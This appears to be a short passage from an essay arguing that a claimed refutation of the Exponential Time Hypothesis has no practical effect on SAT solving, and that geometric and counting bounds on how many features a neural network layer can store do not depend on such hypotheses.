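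None of this makes real formulas easier to solve. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider writes that the algorithm that attains OpenAI's main bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version will ever beat the solvers already in use. A hypothesis about growth rates can therefore be false and still be accurate for every input anyone will ever process.

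The limits on how many features a layer can store or read do not depend on these hypotheses. The Welch bound, the k² bound on linear readout and Adler and Shavit's bound on computation follow from geometry or from counting bits, so a faster algorithm can't overturn them.
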